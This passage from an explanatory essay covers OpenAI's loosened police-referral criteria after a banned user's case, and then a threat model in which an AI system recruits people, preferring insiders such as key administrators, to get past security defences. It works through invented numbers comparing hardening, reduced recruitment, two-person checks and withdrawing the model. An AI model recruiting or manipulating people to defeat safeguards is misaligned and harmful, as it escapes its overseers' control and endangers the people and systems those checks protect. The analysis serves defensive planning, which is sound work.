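OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for telling the police, because a user may be dangerous without naming a target, a weapon and a time. O'Leary says the company would now refer the account it banned in June 2025. She also promises regular reviews of the thresholds for automatic flags and better detection of banned users who return. The letter gives no figures on how many people OpenAI refers or how many of them turn out to be dangerous, so outsiders cannot judge whether the new criteria are better. Altman said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. According to DW, David Eby, then premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

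Varga recommends formal referral procedures for each country, with written thresholds and auditable decisions. This would address the most troubling allegation in the lawsuits, that people concerned with the company's reputation overruled those concerned with safety. It would still be hard to tell a dangerous user from a harmless one, and a company that feared lawsuits might report far too many people.

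The lessons for AI recruitment are less direct. Nobody has shown that ChatGPT had a goal of its own in these conversations. If a model is the recruiter, closing a user's account is the wrong remedy, because it affects only that person and leaves the model able to approach everyone else. The company would have to correct or withdraw the model and warn the people the model had already asked for help. But Tumbler Ridge shows that a company can detect a danger and still fail to stop it. Companies therefore need to decide, before they find a model recruiting, who must be told and who has the authority to switch the model off.

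### When some recruits already have access

The earlier arithmetic treated all attackers alike, but an AI system would have good reason to look for people who can already get past the defences, such as an administrator who issues security keys. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system recruits 100 people who each make one attempt. Five are insiders, who succeed half the time, and the other 95 succeed 10 per cent of the time. Hardening cuts the outsiders' success rate to 2 per cent but leaves the insiders' rate unchanged.

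| Defence | Successes by insiders | Successes by outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 9.5 | 12 |
| Recruitment halved | 1.25 | 4.75 | 6 |
| Hardening | 2.5 | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| Both | 1.25 | 0.95 | 2.2 |

Hardening does better than halving recruitment, but insiders then account for more than half of the remaining successes. Once outsiders face a good check, the most useful next step is therefore to deal with insiders. If requiring two people to agree cut the insiders' success rate from 50 to 10 per cent, the total after hardening would fall from 4.4 to 2.4. Halving recruitment among all 100 instead would lower it only slightly further, to 2.2.

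Fairly small changes to the numbers would put halving recruitment ahead of hardening:

- **More insiders.** With 11 or more insiders among the 100 recruits, halving recruitment does better. A system that chose its targets well could easily exceed that.
- **Weaker hardening.** If outsiders still succeed more than about 3.7 per cent of the time, the advantage of hardening disappears.
- **Displacement.** If about 20 of the 95 outsiders switch to an unprotected target, where 10 per cent succeed, the two defences come out equal.
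- **Better prevention.** A programme that cut recruitment by more than 63 per cent would beat hardening as described here.

Prevention could also be less effective than assumed in the table. If training halved recruitment among outsiders but had no effect on insiders, because the system put more effort into recruiting them, 7.25 successes would remain instead of 6. The phishing trial suggests that halving recruitment may be optimistic even for ordinary staff. If training cut recruitment by only 10 per cent, 10.8 successes would remain.

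An AI system can also recruit on a larger scale. With 1,000 recruits and the same proportion of insiders, every total in the table is ten times as large: 120 successes with no defence, 60 with recruitment halved, 44 with hardening and 22 with both. Using both defences therefore leaves more successes than the 12 in the table with no defence. The real result could be worse, because the people who run the checks might not keep up with ten times as many attempts.

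A recruiter-side measure that cut the number of people reached by 90 per cent would bring the 22 back down to 2.2, but the chance of at least one success would still be about nine in ten. If one success were enough for a catastrophe, defenders would have to cut the number of people reached by a further 95 per cent to bring that chance below 10 per cent. A company that runs the only copy of a model could do this by withdrawing it, provided it noticed the recruiting in time.
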